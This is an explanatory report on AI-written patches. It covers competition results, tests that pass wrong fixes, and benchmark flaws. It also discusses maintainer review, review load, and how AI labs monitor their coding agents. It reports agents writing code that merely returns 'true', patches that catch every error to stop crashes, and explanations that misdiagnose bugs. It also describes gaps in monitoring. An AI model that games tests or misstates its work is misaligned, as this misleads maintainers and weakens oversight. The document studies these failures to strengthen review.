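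DARPA also put the average cost at about $152 per successful task. In DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task could be a patch, an input that proves a vulnerability exists, a verdict on a security alert, or a report linking such findings, so $152 is not the average cost of a patch. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted vulnerability they patched. That figure overstates the cost of a patch because it includes the cost of finding the vulnerabilities and of several teams fixing the same ones. The presentation also shows that all 11 patches for real vulnerabilities were in Java programs. The systems patched none of the six real vulnerabilities they found in C, the main language of the Linux kernel.

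### How the organisers decided that a patch counted

A patch first had to apply cleanly, compile, and stop at least one known crash. Failing any of these checks counted against the team's accuracy. The organisers then ran the project's functional tests, which check that its ordinary features still work. A patch that failed these tests earned no points but carried no penalty, because a real project's automated checks would catch it.

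The patch also had to stop every crash that the organisers or any of the seven teams had produced from the vulnerability it claimed to fix. This is a stricter test than most projects have. For example, a patch that made the quota checker handle only a policy with a blank limit would fail if another team's system had crashed the same line by leaving out the policy. Finally, the organisers picked the smallest set of patches that fixed everything, preferring narrow ones, and counted the rest as inaccurate. After a manual review, they confirmed 31 patches by the winner, Team Atlanta, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the team's patching system.

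A patch can stop a program from crashing without fixing the underlying flaw. Team Atlanta gives the example of wrapping the entry point of a Java program in code that catches every error, which stops the crash but leaves the flaw in place. The team therefore calls a patch that passes its checks "likely correct". Zhang and colleagues found that wrong patches were still common among those that passed automated checks, and some of the same researchers studied the question again with newer agents in March 2026.

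The scoring was lenient towards teams that made many inaccurate submissions. On each challenge, the organisers multiplied a team's points by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was wrong half the time lost only about 6 percent of its points. That made sense for a competition meant to encourage experiments, but reviewing that team's submissions would take up a much larger share of a maintainer's working day.

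### What the competition showed about unattended repair

Four of the planted vulnerabilities were null pointer defects like Google's. One of them needed only a null check to fix. No system found two of the others, both in curl. An input had to pass through steps such as encryption before it reached the faulty line, and the language models kept getting the calculations wrong. Systems that need a crash before they can write a patch therefore couldn't fix these two.

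About half of the planted vulnerabilities were not especially hard to patch. Zhang and colleagues later gave the crashing inputs to Claude Code, running on a model from early 2025, and it correctly patched 33 of the 63. Running Claude Code and a second simple agent on all 63 vulnerabilities cost about $340, and checking their patches by hand took two person-weeks.

The competing systems also left a poorer record than a single coding agent does. Teams uploaded only some of their logs, and the entries were not always in order because many processes ran at once. Zhang and colleagues write that it was usually not feasible to work out why a system had succeeded or failed on a particular vulnerability, even though they had the code, the database and access to the teams. A company could keep better logs, but these systems show that an agent's work can be hard to reconstruct even when nobody is hiding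 anything.

Reliability decided much of the result. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through the final, and another team lost most of its patch points to a bug in the code that submitted its patches. Team Atlanta's system kept running, but the team had found a potentially serious mistake in it hours before the deadline. To protect the testing code, they had told the system not to patch any file with "fuzz" in its path. The organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the test projects, so this rule could have stopped the system from patching anything. The team corrected it in time, though none of the projects in the final turned out to have such a name. These systems were experimental, and outside a competition somebody would have restarted the ones that stopped, but they still depended on people to fix faults in their own software.

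## Patches that pass the tests and patches that are right

An automated repair system submits any patch that passes its checks, so its usefulness depends on how many of those patches are correct. A test is a pair (*x*, *y*) of an input and its expected result. A patched program *P* is plausible for a test suite if *P*(*x*) = *y* for every test in the suite. It is correct if *P*(*x*) is an acceptable result for every input *x* that the program has to handle, including untested inputs.

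In practice, passing a finite test suite can't guarantee that a patch is right. Suppose a policy stores its limit as a 64-bit number. That field has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and a machine running a million tests a second would need more than half a million years to try them all. Any realistic suite omits nearly all of them, so a program can give the right answer for every tested value and a wrong one for the rest. In the extreme case, the program looks up the tested inputs in a list. StrongDM's agents came close to this when they wrote code that simply returned "true".

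Even testing every possible input wouldn't be enough, because someone has to supply the expected results, and an agent that writes its own tests may guess them wrong. Computer scientists call this the oracle problem. A formal proof can cover all inputs, but it also needs a statement of what the program should do.

Automated search makes it more likely that a wrong patch will pass the tests. A programmer usually writes a patch with a purpose in mind, while a repair program may try thousands and keep those that pass. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is correct, and 2 percent of the wrong ones happen to pass. The search then finds about 20 wrong patches for each correct one. Researchers call the wrong ones overfitted, because they fit the tests but not the requirement behind them.

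### What GenProg had really repaired

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found correct ones for only two of the defects.

For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the patches passed the tests. Some test scripts checked only whether the program exited with the success code, so a program that printed the wrong answer could pass. Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting something or making the program stop early. Some of these deletions removed security checks and introduced new vulnerabilities. To show how little GenProg's search added, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27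 defects and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

They also wrote tests to expose each wrong patch and reran GenProg with the stronger suites. It produced no patches. The new tests ruled out the wrong patches, but GenProg found no correct ones to replace them, probably because the correct patches for most of these defects lay outside the changes it could make.

Another 2015 paper, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* by Smith, Barr and colleagues, points out that earlier evaluations had used the same tests to produce a patch and to judge it. Smith and colleagues judged patches with a separate set of tests and found that, on programs that already passed most tests, repair tools were as likely to break a test as to fix one. Novice programmers overfitted too, and the tools did no worse than the novices. But novices are a weak standard of comparison, and Qi and colleagues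 describe the human patches for GenProg's defects as typically correct. Lo and Le Goues later found overfitting in tools that analyse a program's logic, as SemFix does.

### Five kinds of evidence about a patch

Coding agents often write their own tests, so a passing test can be weaker evidence now than it was for GenProg. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (November 2026), Wu, Feng and colleagues audited 39 benchmarks and evaluations from GenProg's time to the present. Six were earlier attempts to classify the field. For each of the other 33, the team recorded five kinds of evidence. The right-hand column applies these to the missing null check.

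| Kind of evidence | What to record | For the blank policy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and exposure of the tests | Who wrote them, and whether the repair system saw them or their results | Whether the agent wrote the blank-policy test itself |
| Behaviour covered | Which inputs and features the tests exercise | Whether any test covers a policy that is missing altogether |
| Basis of the expected results | Whether they come from a requirement, an older version, a person or a model | Whether "let the request through" came from Google or was the agent's guess |
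| Integrity of the test run | Which tests ran, and how the scripts treated errors and skipped tests | Whether the blank-policy test ran at all |
| Final judgement | Who decided that the patch was right, and what they did with doubtful cases | Whether someone who knows the purpose of the quota check decided |

Exposure matters because an agent that revises a patch until it passes a test is using that test to search for the patch. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment on 449 tasks in which the repair system could use automatically generated tests while the researchers kept other tests hidden. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of those failed the hidden ones. After a round of revision guided by the generated tests, 251 passed them, but 64 of those failed the hidden ones. On net, revision added eight patches that passed both sets of tests and 14 that passed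 only the generated tests.

Another team studied how much behaviour a typical benchmark leaves untested by examining 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. The team ran all of the projects' own tests, not just the benchmark's selection, and found that 68 patches were wrong. It then generated new inputs and compared each patched program with the developers' own fix. 260 patches behaved differently, including 215 that had passed the fuller test run. Because a patch can behave differently and still be correct, the researchers inspected 77 of the 260. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

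Tools that generate tests automatically often run the existing program and record what it does as the right answer. The resulting tests protect features that already work, but they can also treat the bug that needs fixing as correct behaviour. In one experiment with the repair tool Nopol, adding such tests reduced new breakage in 16 of 19 relevant cases. Incomplete fixes improved in two cases and got worse in two others.

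Even the test run can mislead. When researchers corrected the software that read SWE-bench Verified's test logs, the verdicts on 79 patches changed. The GenProg experiments used the patched version of PHP, a programming language, to help judge whether that same version passed its tests.

Developers also disagree about whether a patch is correct. In another study in the audit, 189 patches each received five independent judgements from a pool of 35 professional developers, and all five agreed for only 118 patches. Those developers didn't maintain the programs, and a maintainer might have resolved some of the disagreements.

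The audit by Wu and colleagues is better evidence of how checks on patches fail than of how often they fail. They chose studies to cover different ways of checking a patch, many of those studies share the same benchmarks, and no independent raters repeated the coding. They also don't estimate how often patches are wrong overall.

### Team Atlanta's reading of 630 patches

The most detailed figures here on how often recent agents fail come from Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The team, which had won the AI Cyber Challenge, reused the 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted for the final. It combined four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Copilot) with five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in ten configurations.

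Each agent received the source code, an input that crashed the program and the crash log, and had three attempts at a patch. After each attempt, a script applied and compiled the patch, ran the project's tests, tried the crashing input again and returned any error to the agent. The researchers then read all 630 resulting patches, one for each vulnerability and configuration, and cross-checked 456 of them. They counted a patch as wrong if it passed every automated check but didn't properly fix the vulnerability, for instance because it introduced a new bug or changed what the program does.

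The best configurations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, and about 80 percent of the patches that passed their checks were correct. That implies about 56 accepted patches (45 ÷ 0.8), of which about 11 were wrong. The weakest configuration correctly fixed about 36 vulnerabilities, and about 60 percent of its accepted patches were correct, which implies about 60 accepted patches, of which about 24 were wrong. The 2025 figures are from Zhang and colleagues and are for Claude Code with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

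| | Best in 2026 | Weakest in 2026 | Claude Code in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every automated check | about 56 | about 60 | 53 |
| Correct | about 45 | about 36 | 33 |
| Passed the checks but wrong | about 11 | about 24 | 20 |
| No patch passed | about 7 | about 3 | 10 |

Ranking by the automated checks alone would have put the weakest configuration slightly above the best. The figures are rounded, so the order could change, but the checks clearly failed to detect a large difference in quality.

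The improvement since 2025 is real and probably larger than the table shows. Zhang and colleagues ran the older agent three times on each vulnerability and counted a success if any run produced a correct patch. Team Atlanta ran each configuration only once because reading the patches took so much work, so small differences between configurations could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent, and results clearly improved from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. Xu and colleagues found larger differences between repair designs, perhaps because theirs were less alike than Team Atlanta's four general coding agents.

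### How the wrong patches were wrong

Across all ten configurations, the reviewers found 145 patches that passed the checks but were wrong or disputed. Some had more than one fault, so the fault counts add up to 155.

| Fault | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | A correct null check with an early exit that skips later steps |
| Treated the symptom and left the cause | 38 | A bigger block of memory in place of a fix to the size calculation |
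| Added a check that was too weak | 28 | A size limit that still allowed huge memory requests |
| Misused a function or data type | 15 | Reliance on a packet length that an attacker can set |
| Chose the wrong security strategy | 15 | A list of permitted protocols for a feature that the patch should have switched off |
| Divided the reviewers | 4 | A reasonable but imperfect fix |

Google's Service Control checks permissions as well as quotas. A patch that handled a blank limit by exiting the function early would stop the crash and let the request through, as Google wanted, but it might skip the permission check later in the function. The patch would still pass if no test combined a blank limit with a forbidden request.

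These faults do different kinds of harm. A patch that treats only a symptom may leave users about as exposed as before, but the project will close the report and probably stop investigating. A patch that changes normal behaviour can introduce a new fault. Zhang and colleagues describe a patch to an image library that stopped a crash but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colours, and another in which an extra line made part of an encoding routine unreachable. By Team Atlanta's figures, about four in five of the accepted patches from the best agents fixed the vulnerability without doing other damage.

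If a maintainer receives 20 such patches, about four will be wrong on average, and the maintainer can't tell which from the test results. If each patch independently had an 80 percent chance of being right, all 20 would be right only about 1 percent of the time. In practice the errors cluster. All 145 errors came from 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities, so some batches would contain few mistakes and others many.

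Team Atlanta gives no figure for human programmers on the same vulnerabilities, so the study doesn't show whether a 20 percent error rate is worse than a maintainer's. But the projects' own tests and the original crashing input did not catch these mistakes.

### More checks and a choice of patches

Stronger checks seem to help. In the AI Cyber Challenge itself, where teams used older models, 84 percent of Team Atlanta's submitted patches and 79 percent of Trail of Bits' were accurate. Two other teams' figures were 32 and 23 percent, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. According to Zhang and colleagues, the more accurate systems tested patches against several crashing inputs, ran random inputs through the patched program, or had a language model criticise the patch. Another team, Shellphish, reached 100 percent with strict filtering, though the researchers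 think the particular vulnerabilities it patched also helped. The organisers counted redundant patches as inaccurate, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the 2026 study.

Team Atlanta also tried choosing among patches from several agents. For each vulnerability, it gave the accepted patches to another agent, GPT-5.3 Codex running in Copilot, and asked it to pick the one most likely to be correct. The team told this agent only that the patches had passed the automated checks and might still be wrong. On vulnerabilities where at least one accepted patch was wrong, its choices beat each individual agent for every group size from three to ten except seven and eight, where they tied with the best agent. Groups of three did best on average, and larger groups cost more without a reliable gain.

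Team Atlanta suggests that comparing patches makes the good one stand out, because a bad one tends to add redundant checks or touch unrelated code. But comparing them helps only if at least one agent got it right, and agents can make the same mistake. In the network tool Wireshark, many of the agents trusted the same attacker-controlled length, and in the logging library Log4j, many made the same mistake about permitted protocols.

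### What maintainers would merge

A maintainer might reject a patch even if it is correct. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in a study published in March 2026. Four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without being told which patches were written by humans.

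The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches. All of these patches had already entered the official code, so the 32 percent rejection rate reflects disagreement with past decisions or a change in standards. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. If maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's patches, METR reports 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the share of patches that maintainers would merge averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

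Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, so the result doesn't mean that half of those patches were wrong. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. METR also counted patches that maintainers rated as more than 80 percent of the way to being mergeable and found a similar gap, which makes it less likely that the result came from fussiness over final details.

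Code quality also matters for oversight, because unnecessary changes give reviewers more to check. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that stopped at an invalid option when it should have skipped to the next one. The fix was to replace `break` with `continue`. One model made that change and also added a check for empty values that the bug didn't call for. Its patch passed all the tests and may well have been correct, but a reviewer still had to work out why the extra check was there.

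METR thinks that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, so it doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The agents had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. The maintainers reviewed patches for old issues without their usual automated checks, and might have recognised some of the human patches. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI. The newest model dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. METR found weak evidence that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was growing, but this depended on which models it included.

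Neither METR nor Team Atlanta tracked how patches performed in use, so their figures don't include faults that would have appeared only after release. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Team Atlanta's 20 percent comes from reviewers who judged whether a security fix worked, while METR's 50 percent comes from maintainers who judged whether they wanted the code in their project. Team Atlanta's figure is therefore closer to an error rate.

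### Tests that reject correct fixes

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82.

The most common flaw, in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was a test that required one specific way of writing the fix. In a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentioned that name, so working solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from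 a change that had repaired three.

OpenAI chose problems on which a model often failed, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if every other problem were sound, 82 flawed problems would be 16 percent of the 500. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". METR saw less of this problem. Its maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. That sample is small and wasn't selected for difficulty the way OpenAI's was, which could explain much of the difference.

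Memory also helps models pass strict tests. Models have trained on the public projects that supplied the benchmark, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't explicitly mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled from the release notes of Django, a web framework, that a later version had introduced it. A model that does this can pass a test that a competent programmer would fail, without being any better at repairing new bugs. Models are less able to rely on memory with the handwritten vulnerabilities in Team Atlanta's study.

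OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. Some tests demanded details that the task didn't specify, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, more than twice the share found by the automated review.

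A project can't escape this trade-off just by adding tests or filters. Wu and colleagues report an experiment with ten repair tools in which researchers counted how often a tool's first-choice patch was correct. The count was 176 without a filter. It fell to 127 with PATCH-SIM, a filter meant to remove wrong patches, because PATCH-SIM also discarded correct ones. Another filter raised it to 185. When a project has a backlog of security holes, throwing away a good patch can also do harm.

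Benchmarks usually judge a patch by comparing it with the developers' own fix or by running tests written alongside that fix. During live maintenance, no such fix exists yet. Wu and colleagues list four possible substitutes: a written specification, tests derived from the requirements, rules about behaviour that must stay the same, or a maintainer's review. Many projects have little of the first three for the code that needs repair, so the maintainer has to decide whether the patch is right.

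## Reviewing a fix and merely approving it

A maintainer can approve a pull request on GitHub with a few clicks and without understanding the change. The approval looks the same afterwards whether the maintainer spent an hour on the change or ten seconds. After an audit, the maintainer must be able to explain the change. For the missing null check, that means knowing how a blank policy got into the database, whether the new lines catch every kind of blank policy, what else happens to a request that gets through, and whether Google wants it to get through.

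Maintainers approved patches without auditing them long before AI could write any, as the kernel's chain of trust shows. This usually works because somebody, at least the author, understands each patch and can answer questions about it. If an agent wrote the patch and the submitter never worked through it, there may be nobody who can answer those questions.

A fix is opaque if its reviewer cannot work out, in the time available, why the defect arose and why the change removes it. Opacity depends on the reviewer and the deadline as well as the code. For example, a patch to a quota checker can be clear to the engineer who wrote the checker but opaque to a volunteer with one free evening.

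### Size, explanation and time

A fix can be opaque because it is too big to read, its explanation is missing or false, or the reviewer has too little time. These causes often occur together, but even a tiny patch can be opaque.

In October 2026, Linux developers fixed a flaw that let attackers break into some servers over the network without logging in. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes the fix, which changed four lines. The kernel had been releasing memory that another processor core might still be reading. The patch replaced `kfree()`, which releases memory at once, with `kfree_rcu()`, which waits until every reader has finished. The four lines take seconds to read, but they don't show that two cores may be using the same memory, or that this happens only when a connection request carries a rarely used kind of option. A reviewer might need days to work this out from the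 patch alone, but could check it much faster with a good explanation.

Suppose someone fixes the quota checker with a single line that sets a blank limit to zero when the program loads the policy. The program no longer crashes, because the field is no longer blank, and requests go through because the quota checker treats zero as "no limit". The reviewer can explain why the defect arose and why the line removes it, so the fix is not opaque. But suppose a billing program reads the same records and treats a limit of zero as a cancelled account. Nothing in the changed line refers to billing, so the reviewer has no reason to look there. The definition of an opaque fix doesn't cover this case. The reviewer understands the fix but hasn't audited it, because an audit would have to cover everything the change does, including its effects on other programs.

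A very large patch can be easier to review, because size makes a fix opaque mainly when each line needs a separate judgement. Suppose a program reads policy limits directly in 3,000 places, and a patch replaces each of these with a call to one new function that handles blanks. The reviewer reads the function and the short script that made the replacements, runs the script on the old code, and compares the output with the patch. If they match exactly, the reviewer knows what all 3,000 changed lines do and only has to decide whether blanks should be handled the same way in every place.

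The port of Bun falls between these cases. Claude followed a written guide, but a language model doesn't apply a rule identically every time, so nobody could rerun the translation and expect the same million lines. The Rust line that disappeared from the users' version of Bun looked like a faithful translation.

### Wrong explanations and wrong diagnoses

An explanation makes a fix easier to understand only if it is true. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,756 explanations from three repair systems based on language models and labelled each by hand as correct or incorrect.

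One of their examples is another missing null check, in Jackson, a library that reads and writes a common data format. A function returned a piece of text without first checking that the text existed. One repair system, ReInFix, produced a correct explanation and added the check. Another, ThinkRepair, produced an explanation that the function should not return that text at all, although it normally should. ThinkRepair's patch passed every available test but was wrong. A reviewer who knew the function could have rejected the patch from its explanation alone, so even a false explanation can help a reviewer who is able to recognise it as false.

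Nguyen Tung and colleagues also built a tool, MetaReJ, to find false explanations automatically. It generates versions of the faulty program, some with the same bug and others with a different one. It asks the repair system to explain how to fix each version, then asks whether each new explanation also applies to the original program. A system that understood the bug should answer yes for the versions that share it and no for the rest. MetaReJ flags the original explanation if the answers contradict this pattern too often.

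On average, 92 percent of the explanations that MetaReJ flagged were wrong, and it caught 64 percent of the wrong ones. The 92 percent figure makes the tool look better than it is, because high precision is fairly easy to reach when many of the explanations are wrong. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, MetaReJ scored 0.39. It can also miss a mistake that a model defends consistently. A reviewer could use MetaReJ to decide which explanations to distrust first, but could not assume that an unflagged explanation is correct.

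Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, looked for the mistakes behind bad patches. They gave 832 known bugs in Java programs to three language models, including GPT-5. The models had to write a patch for each bug and show some understanding of it, for example by naming the tests that exposed it or predicting which lines would run. They named exactly the right tests for only 23 to 41 percent of the bugs.

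The researchers then read 812 of the repairs by hand and found what they call repair hallucinations in 72.7 percent. In 45.9 percent of the hallucinated repairs, the model had located the cause in the wrong place, and in another 18.5 percent it had chosen the wrong way to fix the bug. The 72.7 percent includes patches that don't compile or that fail the developers' tests, which automated checks would reject, so it is not the error rate for patches that reach a maintainer. The models also had to predict how the program would run, whereas a coding agent can run it and see. The causes matter more for review than the overall rate, because if a model's most common serious mistake is to blame the wrong part of the program, its description of the bug will often send the reviewer there too.

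Tests written by the model don't reliably correct this, since they can contain the same mistake as the patch. Cai and colleagues recorded 185 mistakes in understanding the bugs, of which 46 were tests that left out a condition needed to trigger the bug. Such a test would also pass on the unrepaired program, so passing it is no evidence that the repair works.

Accurate predictions usually accompanied successful repairs, but some patches passed the tests even though the model was wrong about the tests or the program's behaviour. Even if such a patch is fine, a maintainer who learns about the bug from the model's description learns something false, and may rely on it when repairing the same code later.

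### How an agent's explanation steers its reviewer

An agent's pull request usually arrives with the agent's description at the top. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this makes the review less independent. The reviewer reads what the agent meant to do, then checks whether the code does it. Suppose the agent describes the null check with the sentence "A blank policy sets no limit, so the request goes through." The reviewer confirms that the code does this and approves it, but nobody has asked whether a blank policy means "no limit" or is a damaged record.

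Carlucci and colleagues call this rationale-anchored review and argue that it affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones, because both start from the same description. The effect is not new, since human authors describe their patches too, but an agent can write a fluent, detailed description for every patch, even when it has misdiagnosed the bug. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about the review process. Carlucci and colleagues did not compare reviewers with and without the description, so the size of the effect is unknown.

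Withholding the description also has a drawback, since the four-line kernel fix would be nearly unreviewable without one. A reviewer could get much of the benefit of both approaches by first reading only the bug report, writing down what a good fix should do, and then opening the agent's description. This would take a human reviewer extra minutes on every patch. Sumner did something similar on the Bun port when he kept the translator's reasoning from his AI reviewers.

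### A company that doubled its pull requests

Whether reviewers have those minutes depends on how many patches they receive. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

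The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. By then the company had labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The typical pull request also grew, so the increase doesn't seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, each developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests overall as they would have without AI, with 2.1 times as many for features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes. Pull requests for routine upkeep, such as dependency updates and documentation, grew at about the overall rate.

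| | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. People still read code, and the number of pull requests that received a written comment rose by about two thirds. But the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment.

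The table doesn't show how many changes anyone audited, because a reviewer can approve a change without comment after a careful audit, or comment only on a spelling mistake. Auditing does seem to have become harder, though. A team that reviews 50 pull requests a week and spends 30 minutes on each needs 25 hours. At 2.09 times the volume, it gets about 104 pull requests, and the same 25 hours allow about 14 minutes each. If each change also grows from 35 lines to 61, the time per line falls from about 51 seconds to about 14. Unless the team adds hours or has an AI system point out the lines that matter, its reviewers won't have time to understand many fixes that they could have understood in 30 minutes.

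The company relied more and more on AI review, and late in the study it began approving some pull requests automatically. This shortened the average wait. But among changes that still got a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least about 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge. So the company kept up by letting more changes skip human review rather than by making that review faster.

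### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that reverted an earlier change also fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, developers opened more bug fixes in the same repository, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same amount. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That counts in favour of automation, because if the human comments had been stopping many serious faults, reverts should have risen when those comments became rarer.

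A revert happens only when someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change, and decides that undoing the change is the best response. The code that later brought down Google's Service Control ran for two weeks without trouble, and during that time it would have counted as a successful merge. Undiscovered security holes don't cause reverts, and neither does working code that nobody can explain. Teams also sometimes repair a bad change with another change, especially once newer code depends on the first one. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and the difficulty of later maintenance, and that the company may have applied its AI label more often to safer changes.

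The flat rate is decent evidence about faults that show up quickly, but almost no evidence about audits. It also comes from a company with many new repositories and no limit on spending for AI tools, where the researchers expected unusually large gains. Much of the software that AI systems depend on was created before 2022, and in repositories that old, AI raised output by only about 12 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

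### Review of AI-written changes elsewhere

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such traces, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was below 30 percent, or 40 percent in repositories that were active throughout. In early 2024, before coding agents, colleagues reviewed only about half of that group's pull requests, so agents explain only part of the difference.

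*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without any explicit review. About two thirds came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Although newcomers' patches usually get closer review, these went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

Other results suggest the opposite. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated a rate for each project so that the biggest ones would not dominate. The median project merged almost no pull requests without review, whether people or agents had written them. Among projects that did merge agents' work without review, the unreviewed share was 69 percent for tests, 41 percent for restructured code and 25 percent for bug fixes. Reviewers there seem to save their attention for riskier changes, which is sensible, but they later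 rely on those unreviewed tests to judge fixes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, but that requests from four of the five agents drew more comments.

These findings are compatible if most projects still review nearly everything while a minority of very active contributors produce most of the unreviewed changes. The loss of review would then be uneven, which an average for all software would not show. None of the studies tested whether the reviewers could explain what they had approved.

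### Oversight inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories are likely to use agents this heavily, but outsiders can see little of their internal code. Carlucci and colleagues, who described anchored review, also studied the rest of the oversight process, using what the laboratories have published about it.

Anthropic and OpenAI check their coding agents' sessions after they end, so a warning can arrive when the change is already in the code. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, OpenAI's AI monitor covers about 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic and reports about 30 minutes later, while people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. A reviewer who spent 14 minutes on each change and started as soon as the agent finished would be on the third change before the report on the first one arrived. The team could still revert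 the first change then, so late monitoring weakens people's ability to halt a change more than their ability to reverse it.

Agents' mistaken assumptions can also build up in a project over months. Agents write tests and documentation as well as code, and later agents read all of it to learn how the project works, while reviewers use it to judge what looks normal. If an agent consistently assumes that blank fields are harmless, its tests will contain the same assumption, and a later patch that mishandles blank fields will pass those tests.

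The rules can also loosen gradually. Someone grants an agent an exception to get a job done, and nobody withdraws it. Someone deletes a monitoring rule that has never caught a real problem. The number of changes grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but Carlucci and colleagues point out that they are all made under the same pressures and all reduce the safety margin. Supposedly separate safeguards can weaken together because one set of policies governs the developers, the agent, the review and the monitoring. A new model can also suddenly leave a gap in monitoring if the monitor is still set up for the old model's behaviour.

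The published documents do not say who carries out several of the duties they describe, including updating the access rules, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting a model. They name a role that can put a model into temporary use before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw it. The laboratories may well have assigned these duties internally.

California's law SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to publish a safety framework. They must also assess and report on the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, with quarterly summaries. These requirements concern the risk as a whole, so a laboratory could meet them without disclosing how many AI-written changes a person had read.

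Carlucci and colleagues want developers to disclose figures that would show whether safeguards still work: the share of agent activity that monitors cover, the time taken to act on an alert, the number of agent-written pull requests per available reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Some of this information would help an attacker, so they propose publishing only totals or redacted figures and giving the full data in confidence to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. These figures would have revealed the change at He and colleagues' company, which was not visible in its count of merged pull requests.

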